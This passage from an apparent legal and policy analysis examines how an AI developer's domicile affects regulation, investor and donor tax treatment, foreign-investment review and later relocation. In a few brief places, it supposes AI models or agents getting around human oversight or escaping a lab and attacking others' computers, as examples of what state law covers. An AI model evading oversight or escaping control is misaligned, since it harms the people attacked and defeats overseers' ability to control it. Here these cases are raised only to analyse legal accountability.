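California has an unusually strong position because OpenAI works there. The state can describe the testing as Californian conduct, and the witnesses and records are nearby. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in state court on June 1, named several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, even though OpenAI is neither domiciled nor headquartered in Florida. According to Fortune (2026), Florida relies on its unfair trade practices law and alleges that ChatGPT continues to harm Floridians.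 Boone counted at least eight states with suits over the chatbot by November.

Private groups are suing companies across the AI industry under the same Californian law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. Unlike the attorney general, private claimants have to show that the conduct caused them to lose money or property, so these groups may find it harder to have their cases heard. The companies' different domiciles are unlikely to affect the result much.

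### Where a developer's home still counts

Domicile and headquarters have more influence on voluntary cooperation with governments. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's equivalent tested models from both companies later that year, though neither is British, so a lab can also make such an agreement with a foreign government.

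Governments find it harder to trust foreign labs. Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear weapons agency to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear information, and officials would hesitate to share the secrets needed for such tests with a foreign-controlled lab. A lab in Zurich could ask the British institute to test its models for other dangers, but it would have less claim on the institute's time than a lab in London. Labs based outside the EU can more easily join its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it, while Meta refused.

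A regulator can also investigate a developer more easily when it is close to the developer's headquarters. After the Hugging Face attack, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers. California could demand them from a company whose leadership, staff and records are in San Francisco. Even so, Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. California's authority over OpenAI's charitable parent gives him another source of information, which he would not have at Anthropic.

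California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general. An engineer doing this work in San Francisco is protected whether the employer is registered in Delaware or Switzerland, but one whose lab has moved to Singapore would probably have to rely on Singapore's law.

Inside the EU, the choice of country matters less for AI models than for privacy. Under data protection law, a company's main European office determines which national regulator takes the lead, which is why Ireland supervises so many American technology companies. The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose AI models, so a lab has the same supervisor in Dublin, Paris or Berlin.

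### Models that never leave the lab

Where a lab works matters most for models it does not release. The market-based rules leave a gap for these models, which is important because Bonta's complaint describes the models OpenAI is developing as "drastically more advanced" than those on sale.

The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. But the European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A lab that used an unreleased model to screen messages from its European customers would probably be covered, while a lab in Zurich that used the same model only to design its successor probably would not. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines, which do not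 bind the courts, give no significant explanation of how the duties apply during development.

California regulates internal use directly. A large developer's safety framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of such risks, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries. New York's law may also cover a model that a company develops and uses only within New York, since it does not require a sale.

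Switzerland has no comparable law. Its government decided in February 2025 to adapt existing laws and ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention instead of copying the EU's act. If the hypothetical Zurich lab kept its researchers in San Francisco, its unreleased models would still come under SB 53 once the lab was large enough. If the researchers and the models moved to Zurich, California could argue that SB 53's wording still covered a lab that sold other models to Californians, but its case would be much weaker.

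New federal powers could make the American side of this gap smaller or larger. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems in American commerce unless they took part in a federal testing programme. This would apply equally to Swiss and Delaware labs selling in America. The effect of a power to block training before any sale would depend on where it applied. If Congress limited it to training in the United States, a lab could avoid it by training abroad. If Congress applied it to American companies everywhere, as it does with sanctions, domicile would matter a great deal, because a Delaware company would be bound even when training in Norway.

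Federal law could also remove some state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal those laws by itself. If a court or Congress set them aside, developers in every state and country would benefit, so this possibility gives founders no reason to prefer one domicile over another.

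### Would a lightly regulated country free a developer?

If the Zurich lab moved its registered office to a country with no AI law but changed nothing else, it would still be selling in Europe and working in California, so both sets of rules would still apply.

If the lab also moves its staff and computers but keeps its customers in Berlin and Los Angeles, it gains a little. For Europe, it still needs documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of its training data and a representative. For California, it must still publish a safety framework if its models and revenue are above the thresholds. Once it has written these documents for one large market, an exemption at home saves it hardly anything.

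The lab would mainly gain less scrutiny of what it does before release. Its testing would no longer take place in California, state investigators would struggle to question its engineers, and the duties on internal use would be harder to enforce. This could be a reason to move for a company that wants to take more risks in the laboratory, but it is closer to a drawback for a mission-driven lab, because partners and customers would have fewer outside checks on its promises. California could still sue over damage in the state if the lab's agents escaped and attacked computers there.

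A lab that changed its domicile would escape most AI-specific rules only if it also gave up its European and American customers. It would then have to pay for its computers without revenue from the two richest markets for its product.

### A research non-profit that sells nothing

Most research non-profits never train a model large enough for these laws to apply. An organisation that tests other companies' models or studies how they work generally does not count as the provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, an organisation that modifies an existing model becomes responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

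A non-profit that trains a general-purpose model and publishes the weights is not exempt from the EU's AI Act just because it charges nothing. The act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but a model that anyone may download and use in a business probably fails that test. The non-profit can still use the exemption for open models if the licence is truly free and the model is below the systemic risk threshold. Above that threshold, it has the same duties as a company such as OpenAI. The exemption removes the duty to appoint a representative and most of the paperwork, but the non-profit would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

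California's SB 53 makes no exception for non-profits, but its penalties apply only to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller non-profit that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a short report when it released the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but would face no penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit, would be well below the threshold even if it received all of the C$300 million that Canada and Germany have promised it in a single year. A non-profit that controls a commercial lab has to count the lab's revenue too, so a foundation that owns a successful AI company could not avoid the penalties by using a small research arm.

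New York exempts some academic work (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*), but an independent institute that does similar research to a university may not qualify.

A research non-profit has no market to bring it under foreign AI laws, so the ordinary law of the place where it works affects it more. For example, non-profit research organisations in the EU may copy works they have lawful access to for text and data mining even if the copyright owners object, while commercial developers must respect an owner's refusal. A non-profit could lose this exception if a company had decisive influence over it and privileged access to its results. The exception depends on the organisation's legal form and on where it does the copying, so registering in the Netherlands would not help a team that collected all its data in Montreal.

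A non-profit that sells nothing could also face a case like Bonta's, because public nuisance does not require a customer. If a charity in San Francisco let experimental agents escape and attack other people's computers, California could ask a court to stop its tests, whatever the charity's purpose and wherever it was registered.

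## How does domicile affect investors and donors?

An AI lab's domicile matters more to its funders than to the governments that regulate its models. American venture investors strongly prefer Delaware. Donors care mainly about a charity's country of domicile, because their tax relief depends on it.

### Why venture investors prefer Delaware

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights such as vetoes over certain decisions and a first claim on the money if the company is sold cheaply. Many American deals start from model contracts that the National Venture Capital Association, an industry body, wrote with Delaware companies in mind. If the start-up is incorporated in Delaware, the lawyers can concentrate on the price and the size of the stake. With a Dutch company, they first have to find out whether Dutch law allows each right and what could replace it if not.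 WilmerHale says that future directors and buyers of the business will also know Delaware's rules.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Legal Constraints to Startup and VC Growth* argues that most venture-backed American start-ups choose Delaware for its flexible company law, not for tax or hiring reasons. Weiss, however, lists tax among the reasons. Both can be right, because federal tax law gives investors a reason to prefer an American company to a foreign one but treats Delaware and California companies alike.

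One such tax rule is the relief for "qualified small business stock". If an individual buys newly issued shares in a small American company and keeps them for five years, the profit can be free of federal tax, up to the larger of $15 million and ten times the purchase price. If an early backer buys shares in a lab for $1 million and later sells them for $9 million, the relief could save about $1.9 million in tax on the $8 million profit. The shares can qualify if the lab is a PBC, but not if it is a Swiss company.

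Large AI labs soon become too large for this relief. The company's assets must not exceed $75 million immediately after it issues the shares, so investors in a lab's $100 million first round would not qualify. The lab's founders and earliest employees may still benefit.

A second rule can make foreign shares unattractive to American investors. They face heavy taxes and extra paperwork if the company is a "passive foreign investment company", a category Congress designed for offshore investment funds. A foreign start-up can meet the definition by accident if it has no sales yet and holds mostly cash from its last funding round.

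### What the incorporation studies found

Broughman, Fried and Ibrahim (2014), in *Delaware Law as Lingua Franca*, tested whether familiarity in itself attracts companies to Delaware by analysing where 1,850 American start-ups with venture capital chose to incorporate. They reasoned that most investors know two sets of company law, Delaware's and their own state's. A start-up in Ohio whose backers all live there can use Ohio law. If a Boston fund also invests, Delaware law may be the only one that all the backers know.

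The data cover each company's investors and domicile at each funding round. Fried (2013), summarising an earlier version of the study, reports that having out-of-state investors in a round made a company significantly more likely to be in Delaware or move there. The effect was weaker if those investors had already backed companies incorporated in the start-up's home state. This is good evidence that familiarity matters, because investors who simply thought Delaware's law was better would still have asked for it. In the published version, familiarity appeared to matter more than the flexibility of a state's law or the quality of its judges.

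Lawyers' advice may explain part of this. Anderson (2018), in *The Delaware Trap*, argues that some prominent studies of incorporation reached misleading results because they ignored which law firm advised the company. A start-up that raises money from investors in another state may also hire a national law firm that recommends Delaware to every client. Anderson suggests that law firms may steer clients towards states that suit the firms, and that companies then find it hard to leave.

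More recently, *Explaining Delaware's Dominance* (Eldar and Magnolfi, 2026) emphasises differences between companies and their demand for flexible law. If these mainly explain Delaware's lead, a lab that wants a trust to elect its board has grounds to choose Delaware whatever its investors are used to. If familiarity matters more, the lab could be at a disadvantage with investors if it chooses better law elsewhere. For instance, Nevada's benefit corporation law lets founders name an outsider to enforce the mission, but few investors have dealt with it.

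### What happens to start-ups registered abroad?

Y Combinator, a Californian programme that invests $500,000 in each start-up it accepts, takes only companies incorporated in the United States, Canada, the Cayman Islands or Singapore. Nathoo explains in *The Y Combinator Deal* that founders of companies incorporated elsewhere must "flip" them by setting up a parent company in one of these four places. The original company becomes a subsidiary and can keep operating in its home country.

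A flip could undo a mission lock. If the hypothetical Zurich lab became the subsidiary of a new Delaware company, the Swiss foundation would swap its shares in the lab for shares in the parent. Any special powers the foundation had over the lab would also have to go into the parent's charter, because whoever controls the parent chooses the lab's board.

Y Combinator briefly stopped accepting Canadian companies. It removed Canada from the list on its website in November 2025, according to BetaKit's *Y Combinator website no longer lists Canada*. BetaKit's *Y Combinator reverses decision, will invest in Canadian-domiciled startups again* reports that it restored Canada in February 2026, after more than a week of protest from Canadian founders and investors. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, had defended the removal by saying that Canadian start-ups in the programme that reincorporated in the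 United States were worth twice as much on average as those that stayed incorporated in Canada.

That comparison doesn't show that moving made the companies more valuable. Tan also said that all of Y Combinator's best Canadian companies reincorporate in the United States, so those that moved may have been worth more anyway. Chris Neumann, a former partner at the Canadian firm Panache Ventures, told BetaKit that almost every American venture firm will invest in a Canadian company.

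Staying in Canada has tax advantages too. Fasken's *Stress-testing the U.S. Flip* (2026) points to the benefits of being a "Canadian-controlled private corporation", such as a more generous tax credit for research spending. A company loses this status if a Delaware parent takes control of it. For a young lab that spends nearly all its money on research, the credit could be worth more than easier access to American investors.

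The European Commission wants to give start-ups a company form that investors would recognise across the EU. In March 2026 it proposed "EU Inc.", an optional form that would exist alongside the 27 national ones. A company could register in any member state (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). On October 23, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position. According to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026), the Council kept online registration within two days for at most €100 but dropped a central register and a chapter on insolvency.

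Parliament still had to adopt a position before it could negotiate with the Council. Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) described obstacles that made adoption by the end of 2026 difficult. Even if the law passes, investors will need time to learn it, and it won't have the century of case law that Delaware has. If the final version leaves insolvency to each member state, a fund that backs one EU Inc. in Lisbon and another in Warsaw will still need advice on both Portuguese and Polish insolvency law.

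### How much has Mistral raised in France?

Mistral, a French AI developer, raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Its law firm, Orrick (2026), calls this the largest share sale by a private European technology company. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round. The American firms General Catalyst and Andreessen Horowitz also took part, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz had urged founders to leave Delaware for Nevada a year earlier, but it evidently doesn't require the companies it invests in to be domiciled in either state.

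Mistral has raised about €5.8 billion since 2023, including the four earlier rounds listed by Orrick (2025). A French domicile therefore does not prevent an AI company from raising billions, some of it from American funds.

American labs have raised far more than Mistral. The French Tech Journal (2026) put Anthropic's fundraising at around $100 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Mistral raised about $3.4 billion in its September round. Domicile probably explains little of this gap, because Anthropic had better-selling models, much higher revenue and two of the world's largest cloud companies among its backers. Mistral is an ordinary commercial company, so its success does not show whether investors would accept a French lab controlled by a foundation.

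### Did Anthropic's structure deter investors?

Weiss argues that unusual governance can deprive a company of capital and talent. Start-ups normally divide control between founders and investors, which helps build trust between people with different skills and attitudes to risk. Giving control to outsiders with no money at stake disrupts that arrangement. Weiss considers the disadvantages too great for most AI start-ups. In June 2026 Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that Anthropic's status as a PBC might lead some investors to value its shares less.

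Anthropic told investors on the cover of its registration statement that its governance was "novel". It then made the largest initial public offering on record, selling 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, for about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day and fell below the offer price within a week, but Fortune reported they were about 45% above it by December 4.

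The sale shows that investors will buy a very large number of shares that give them almost no say in the company, though not that they paid full price. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. If buyers would have paid 5% more for an ordinary company with the same products, the structure reduced Anthropic's value by about $75 billion, nearly as much as the offering raised. Nobody can observe what buyers would have paid for the ordinary company, and Anthropic's share price swung by much more than 5% in the weeks after the sale.

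Anthropic was also one of the most sought-after companies in the world. Investors who wanted a large stake in a leading AI developer had few alternatives, so they may have accepted terms they would refuse from a small lab with no revenue. Weiss's argument is about most AI start-ups, so one exceptional success does not refute it.

Investors may object more to limits on profit than to limits on votes. Anthropic's public shareholders gave up control but kept an uncapped claim on profits. OpenAI's earlier structure capped investors' returns, and $19 billion of its funding was reportedly at risk if it did not restructure. Both companies were in Delaware, so a familiar domicile was not enough to preserve OpenAI's unusual terms. Two companies are too few to settle this, but founders who need billions would do better to negotiate over who elects the board than over how much investors can earn.

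A Delaware domicile probably helped Anthropic's buyers judge what they were buying. Their lawyers could compare the founders' special share with similar shares at other listed companies and concentrate on the trust. If Anthropic had been a Dutch company owned by a *stichting*, investors would also have had to assess an unfamiliar legal system. There has been no comparable sale from which to estimate the cost of that.

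### Which governments review an investment?

Foreign investment can also trigger a government review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can examine foreign investments in American businesses, and the president can block a deal or force the investor to sell. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the Biden administration had made a Saudi venture fund sell its stake in Rain AI, a Californian chip start-up backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman.

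CFIUS reviews any foreign purchase that gives control of an American business. For businesses with sensitive technology or personal data, it can also review a small stake that comes with a board seat, access to secret technical information or a say in important decisions. Certain investors from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand are exempt from this second kind of review, but Swiss investors are not.

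| Rules | What triggers them | Does the lab's domicile matter? |
|---|---|---|
| US review of foreign investment | A foreign investor gains control of a business in the United States, or certain rights in a sensitive one | Little when the lab sells shares; more when it buys an American company |
| US limits on investment abroad | An American invests in certain AI, chip or quantum companies with links to China | Yes, but headquarters and ownership count too |
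| French review | An investor from outside the EU gains control of a sensitive French business, or more than 25% of its votes | Yes, for a company under French law |
| British review | Anyone, including a British buyer, gains more than 25% of a business doing certain sensitive work, including some AI | Little; the rules can cover a foreign company active in Britain |

If the Zurich lab registered in Switzerland, its investors would still be subject to American review, because its San Francisco office is an American business. The lab would also count as foreign if it tried to buy an American start-up, because the Swiss foundation controls it, and CFIUS could review the purchase. An American-owned lab in Delaware could make the same purchase without that review.

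Since January 2025, US Treasury rules on investment abroad have barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that train very large models, and required them to report others. Congress wrote these rules into a statute in December 2025. Registering a company offshore does not exempt investments in it if the business is really Chinese. Semafor reported in 2025 that the Treasury had questioned the American firm Benchmark about its investment in Manus, even though Manus's parent was registered in the Cayman Islands.

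In the EU, each member state decides whether to approve an investment. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed on a revision that would require every member state to screen foreign investment in sensitive fields, including some AI. Investors can often stay below the thresholds that trigger screening. The investors in Mistral's September round together bought only about a seventh of the company, so no new investor could have crossed France's 25% threshold through that round alone.

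### Which charities can donors support tax-free?

Americans can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income only if the charity was formed in the United States, apart from limited exceptions in a few tax treaties. The deduction saves people with the highest incomes up to 35 cents of federal tax per dollar given. Such a donor could save almost $350,000 by giving $1 million to a research institute formed in Delaware, but would normally save nothing by giving it to a similar institute formed in Geneva. The deduction is the same whichever American state the charity is formed in.

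Foreign charities can partly solve the problem by working with an American one. Many foreign universities have "friends of" charities in the United States, which collect tax-deductible gifts and make grants abroad. The American charity must keep real control over the money, so it cannot promise to pass on every gift automatically. This gives a second board, governed by American law, some influence over the foreign organisation's budget.

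Large American foundations can fund foreign groups in two ways. A foundation can establish that the group is equivalent to an American public charity, or it can investigate the group beforehand, sign an agreement on how the group will use the grant and collect reports afterwards. Both take some legal work but are routine for big donors. LawZero, in Montreal, had no American domicile but won early support from American foundations. An institute that depends on hundreds of small donors would find it harder to manage without an American domicile.

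The EU is more open to gifts across its internal borders. A German taxpayer, Hein Persche, gave goods worth about €18,000 to a care home in Portugal, and the German tax office refused a deduction because the charity was Portuguese. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that a member state cannot refuse a deduction solely because the charity is in another member state, if the charity meets the same conditions as a domestic one. The donor has to prove that it does, which can take more effort than a small gift is worth. Swiss foundations cannot count on the same treatment, and Britain stopped giving relief for gifts to EU charities in 2024.

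### Can a government use a charity's tax status against it?

A charity's tax status gives its home government a possible means of pressure. In 2025 President Trump said that his administration would take away Harvard University's tax exemption during a wider dispute with it. That September he directed the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, to ensure that tax-exempt groups were not financing political violence. In 2024 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to let the Treasury secretary revoke the tax exemption of groups the secretary found to support terrorism, but the Senate did not pass it.

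American law provides some protection, since the president may not ask the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer and a charity that loses its exemption can challenge the decision in court. But the case could take years, and donors who are unsure whether their gifts are deductible may stop giving long before it ends. An AI safety charity that depends on a few large gifts each year might have to lay off its staff even if it later won.

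Losing the exemption would not cancel the charity's mission, which the attorney general could still enforce.

Moving the charity abroad would not remove this risk either. From 2012, Canada's tax agency ran a special programme of audits into charities' political activities, and several charities that had criticised the government's environmental policy said they had been targeted. A foreign charity with American funders would also still be exposed to pressure from the US government, which can threaten the funders' own tax status. A lab can reduce this risk without changing its domicile by raising money in several countries.

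### Influence that comes with the money

An organisation's domicile can make it harder for shareholders to remove the board or change the mission, but it does not reduce the need for funders' money. In a July 2025 memo to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed taking money from investors in the Gulf. He acknowledged that the prospect of their investing again could give them some soft power over the company, even if they had no formal control. Basing Anthropic in another country, such as Switzerland, would not change that.

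Investors can also be customers or suppliers. In 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, put €1.3 billion into Mistral, three quarters of that year's funding round, and received about 11% of the company and a seat on an advisory committee that discusses strategy. The same day, ASML (2025) announced that it would use Mistral's models in its products and research. French company law and Mistral's articles affect ASML's votes but not its importance as a customer.

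Moving a lab's registered office also does not change its contracts for computing power or the leverage they give suppliers. If a contract lets the supplier withdraw after a change in the lab's ownership or structure, the move could give the supplier a chance to demand better terms.

An investor can negotiate for a board seat, a veto or access to information, but the law of the domicile determines whether those rights are valid and what duties directors owe the company. Founders who want to protect a mission should therefore read the investment agreement as closely as the charter.

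## Can an organisation change its domicile later?

A Delaware company can become a Nevada or Texas company within months, usually without triggering tax. Moving a successful lab abroad is much harder, because the tax authorities may treat the move as a sale. A charity may also have to satisfy the officials who supervise it.

### Moving to another American state

Companies usually move between states by conversion. The board adopts a plan with a new charter, the shareholders vote on it, and the company files documents in both states. It remains the same legal person and keeps its contracts, staff and debts. Orrick warns that the bylaws and main investor agreements also need redrafting to fit the new state's law, and that investors can decide whether the plan succeeds. Federal tax law generally treats a conversion as a change of form, so neither the company nor its shareholders owe tax on it.

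To leave Delaware, a company needs approval from holders of a majority of the voting power. Until 2022, leaving by conversion required unanimous consent, but a company could already leave by merging into a subsidiary in another state, which needed only a majority. The legislature then changed the conversion rule. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* wrongly reports that leaving took unanimous consent until 2022 and that a court ruling changed this.

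Shareholders who vote against a conversion can generally make a private company buy them out at a price a court sets. Those in a listed company usually cannot, because they can sell on the stock market.

### What the Tripadvisor ruling means for objectors

In 2023 the boards of Tripadvisor and its parent company approved converting both companies from Delaware to Nevada corporations. The shareholder vote would have failed without the controlling shareholder's support, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Corporate Conversion out of Delaware Under Blue Skies* (2025). Other shareholders sued.

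The Court of Chancery let the case proceed. According to *Delaware Departures* (2025), the court reasoned that the people in charge would gain protection from lawsuits, to the other shareholders' detriment. It therefore applied the "entire fairness" test, which requires defendants to prove that both the process and the result were fair. The judge still refused to block the move, leaving damages as the only possible remedy.

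On February 4, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision and applied the business judgment rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies the Business Judgment Rule to Fiduciary Duty Claims* reports that the court found the benefits of Nevada law highly speculative. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court, Holds Business Judgment Review Applicable* (2025) notes that the shareholders had not pointed to any existing or threatened lawsuit that the move would help the defendants avoid. Lawyers already advised companies to move on a "clear day", when they have no lawsuit or major deal under way, and the ruling gives boards a stronger reason to do so.

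An objector now has a reasonable chance only with evidence that the board is moving the company to avoid a particular claim, or that a controller will get a material benefit that other shareholders will not. This makes a mission harder to enforce, because a mission lock mostly guards against future misconduct. If a Delaware PBC becomes an ordinary Nevada company when no dispute is pending and drops a safety promise two years later, its shareholders could complain only of a risk at the time of the move, and Nevada law would govern the directors by the time the harm occurred.

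The European Union gives objectors more protection. Mercator's *The EU Mobility Directive and implications for Germany, France and the Netherlands* describes a 2019 directive that lets limited companies move between member states without dissolving. Shareholders who vote against such a move can demand cash for their shares, and national authorities must block moves made for abusive or fraudulent purposes.

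### Moving an American lab abroad

Delaware lets a company convert directly into a foreign one if the other country accepts the conversion. Switzerland accepts it in principle, but Germany has no such procedure for American companies. The common alternative is to create a new parent company, as in the "flip" that Y Combinator requires. Osborne Clarke explains that the new parent gives its own shares to the start-up's shareholders in exchange for theirs.

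The owners of a lab in San Francisco could swap their shares for shares in a new Swiss parent company in the same way. Swiss law would then govern the parent, but the lab, now its American subsidiary, would still own the models and employ the researchers. The group would have to transfer the intellectual property separately, which can trigger a large tax bill.

When a lab sells its models to a Swiss company in the same group, US tax law treats the sale as made at market value, even though no money comes in from outside the group. The table below shows the tax on three such sales. It assumes a federal rate of 21%, ignores state and foreign taxes, and assumes that the United States accepts the buyer as foreign. The "remaining tax cost" is what the lab has spent on the models but not yet deducted from its taxable income.

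| | Young lab | Successful lab | Successful lab with past losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value of the models | $50 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Remaining tax cost | $10 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Untaxed gain | $40 million | $800 million | $800 million |
| Past losses used | None | None | $500 million |
| Tax at 21% | $8.4 million | $168 million | $63 million |

Founders who expect to want a foreign domicile therefore save a lot of money by moving early. A lab could avoid the immediate tax bill by licensing its models to the Swiss company and paying tax on the fees each year, but the American company would still own the models.

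American anti-inversion rules limit the tax benefits of moving abroad only on paper. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, the United States taxes that parent as an American company. If they own between 60% and 80%, it treats the parent as foreign, but the old company cannot use past losses to reduce the tax on assets it transfers. The lab in the last column would then owe $168 million. A group is exempt from these rules if at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets and income are in the new country. A lab still based in San Francisco could not meet that test.

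These rules don't forbid the move. Founders who want Swiss company law and are willing to pay American taxes can still adopt it, though Switzerland may tax the parent too. If the United States treats the parent as foreign and Americans receive more than half of its shares, those Americans generally owe tax on the gain in their old shares, even though they received no cash. Employees with valuable shares would have good reason to vote against such a move.

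EU law also requires member states to tax a company's untaxed gains when it moves its tax residence or assets out of the country, though a company moving within the EU can pay over five years. A government can also raise exit taxes while a company is preparing to leave. In 2020, when Unilever was about to merge its Dutch parent into its British one, a Dutch opposition party proposed an exit tax that the company said would cost it about €11 billion. Unilever completed the move before parliament had passed any such tax.

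A lab that waits until a government turns hostile may be able to move its registered office but not its best model. Creating a Swiss parent company doesn't involve exporting technology, but copying model weights to a Swiss data centre is an export. The United States has abandoned its general control on weights, so most labs could probably send theirs to Switzerland without a licence. But the Commerce Department can still require a licence overnight by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. China also blocked the sale of Manus even after the company had moved to Singapore.

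### Langdock's return to Germany

Langdock, a Berlin start-up that gives businesses access to AI models, moved its parent company from the United States to Germany in 2026. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) calls the move highly unusual and puts the cost in the millions. Langdock probably had an American parent because Y Combinator, one of its main backers, does not accept companies domiciled in Germany.

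Langdock wants to become a "European hyperscaler" (a very large cloud provider) and profit from Europe's wish to depend less on American technology. It also plans to invest in its own data centre, according to Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Gegen den Trend*.

Steiger (2026), in *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?*, reports that an American company, Langdock Inc., still owned the whole German operating business in June 2026. By mid-September, a German holding company had taken over all the shares in that business. The holding company had started as a ready-made shell, which saves the time needed to form a new one. The visible part of the move thus took three months at most, though the planning may have begun much earlier.

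The American investors probably had to agree, because venture investors normally hold a veto over such changes. Langdock says that founders and employees based in Europe own 80% of the shares. Steiger, a Swiss lawyer, found it unclear what had happened to the American investors and who ultimately controls the company. Two companies with "Trust" in their names hold some of the shares, but the three founders own both, so neither company provides the independent check that Anthropic's trust is meant to provide.

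The move was also easier than a frontier lab's would be. Langdock already operated in Germany and relied largely on other companies' models, so it had no valuable weights to take out of the United States. That reliance also meant its customers gained little protection from the move. Steiger points out that the service still runs mainly on American infrastructure and AI, which the US government could still restrict.

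### Why charities are harder to move

A company's shareholders can approve a move because they own the company. A charity has no owners, and its assets stay bound to their declared purpose wherever they go. If a donor gave money for AI safety research, a new board in another country cannot use it to build products.

A charity can move between American states fairly easily if its purpose stays the same. Since 2018 the IRS has generally not required a charity that reincorporates in another state to reapply for tax exemption. Moving abroad usually means forming a new charity with a matching purpose and transferring the assets to it. A Californian charity must give the attorney general 20 days' notice before transferring substantially all of its assets, and a New York charity needs the approval of the attorney general or a court. Delaware has no comparable routine check, but its attorney general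 can sue. American donors normally can't deduct gifts to the new foreign charity.

Leaving Switzerland also involves officials, because a foundation cannot change its charter without its supervisory authority. Founders who choose a strictly supervised domicile can therefore expect the supervisor to have a say in any later move.

RISC-V International had little to transfer when it moved to Switzerland. A charity that controls a commercial lab would have to transfer shares worth billions, and officials would want to know whether the new owner could use them as effectively for the mission.

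### Escaping a hostile state, or a mission

Companies have moved their domicile to protect their assets from an invader. When Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, the electronics maker Philips moved its legal seat to Curaçao, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The move helped keep its foreign businesses out of German control, but Germany took control of its factories in Eindhoven.

It is often hard to tell whether an organisation is fleeing persecution or accountability. In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group chartered in the state, alleging that its leaders had misused its money. In January 2021 the NRA filed for bankruptcy in Texas and announced that it would reincorporate there to escape what it called a corrupt political and regulatory environment. A federal judge dismissed the bankruptcy because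 the NRA had filed it to gain an unfair advantage in the lawsuit and avoid New York's supervision.

Both the NRA and James had a point. James had called the NRA a terrorist organisation before she took office, and a New York court later refused to let her dissolve it. But in 2024 a jury found that its former chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, had misused its money and owed it more than $4 million. If the NRA could have left New York easily, the move would have protected it from a hostile official, but it would also have protected LaPierre from a justified claim.

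An AI lab's managers could describe a move in equally sympathetic terms, saying that California had become hostile to AI when their real objection was to an attorney general who insisted on the mission. Such moves could become more tempting. Inference Magazine expects AI to give companies more choice over where they operate, because software agents can shift between data centres more easily than people can move house. A lab that needed few human staff would have less reason to stay in San Francisco, though it would still depend on chips and electricity.

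### Charter terms that restrict a move

Founders who want their charter to restrict a move have to name the type of transaction precisely. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required a two-thirds vote for certain amendments. When the company planned to convert from a Delaware company into a Nevada one, a shareholder argued that the conversion would replace the whole charter and so also needed a two-thirds vote. In November 2024 the Court of Chancery held that a simple majority was enough, because the clause did not cover conversions.

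Investors already protect themselves against this. The National Venture Capital Association's model charter bars certain changes without the preferred shareholders' consent, whether the company makes them by amendment, merger, "statutory conversion" or otherwise. A lab could use the same wording to give a mission trust a veto. The veto should also cover a sale or exclusive licence of the lab's main models. Otherwise, managers could leave the company where it is and move its valuable assets elsewhere.

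Canada has gone further with companies it used to own. The statute that privatised Air Canada required the airline's articles to keep its head office in the Montreal area, and it also forbids the airline to seek a new domicile abroad. Shareholders can't repeal a statute, so this binds the airline more firmly than an ordinary charter clause would. An AI lab could not write such a law, but a government that funds the lab could ask for something similar.

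The legal form can also limit a move. Langdock's new parent is a *Societas Europaea* (SE), a type of company created by EU law. According to Guichet.lu's *European company (SE)*, an SE can move to another member state without losing its legal personality, but it must move its real headquarters too, and moving its registered office outside the EU dissolves it. An SE can usually get around these limits after two years by converting into an ordinary national company, which follows that country's rules instead.

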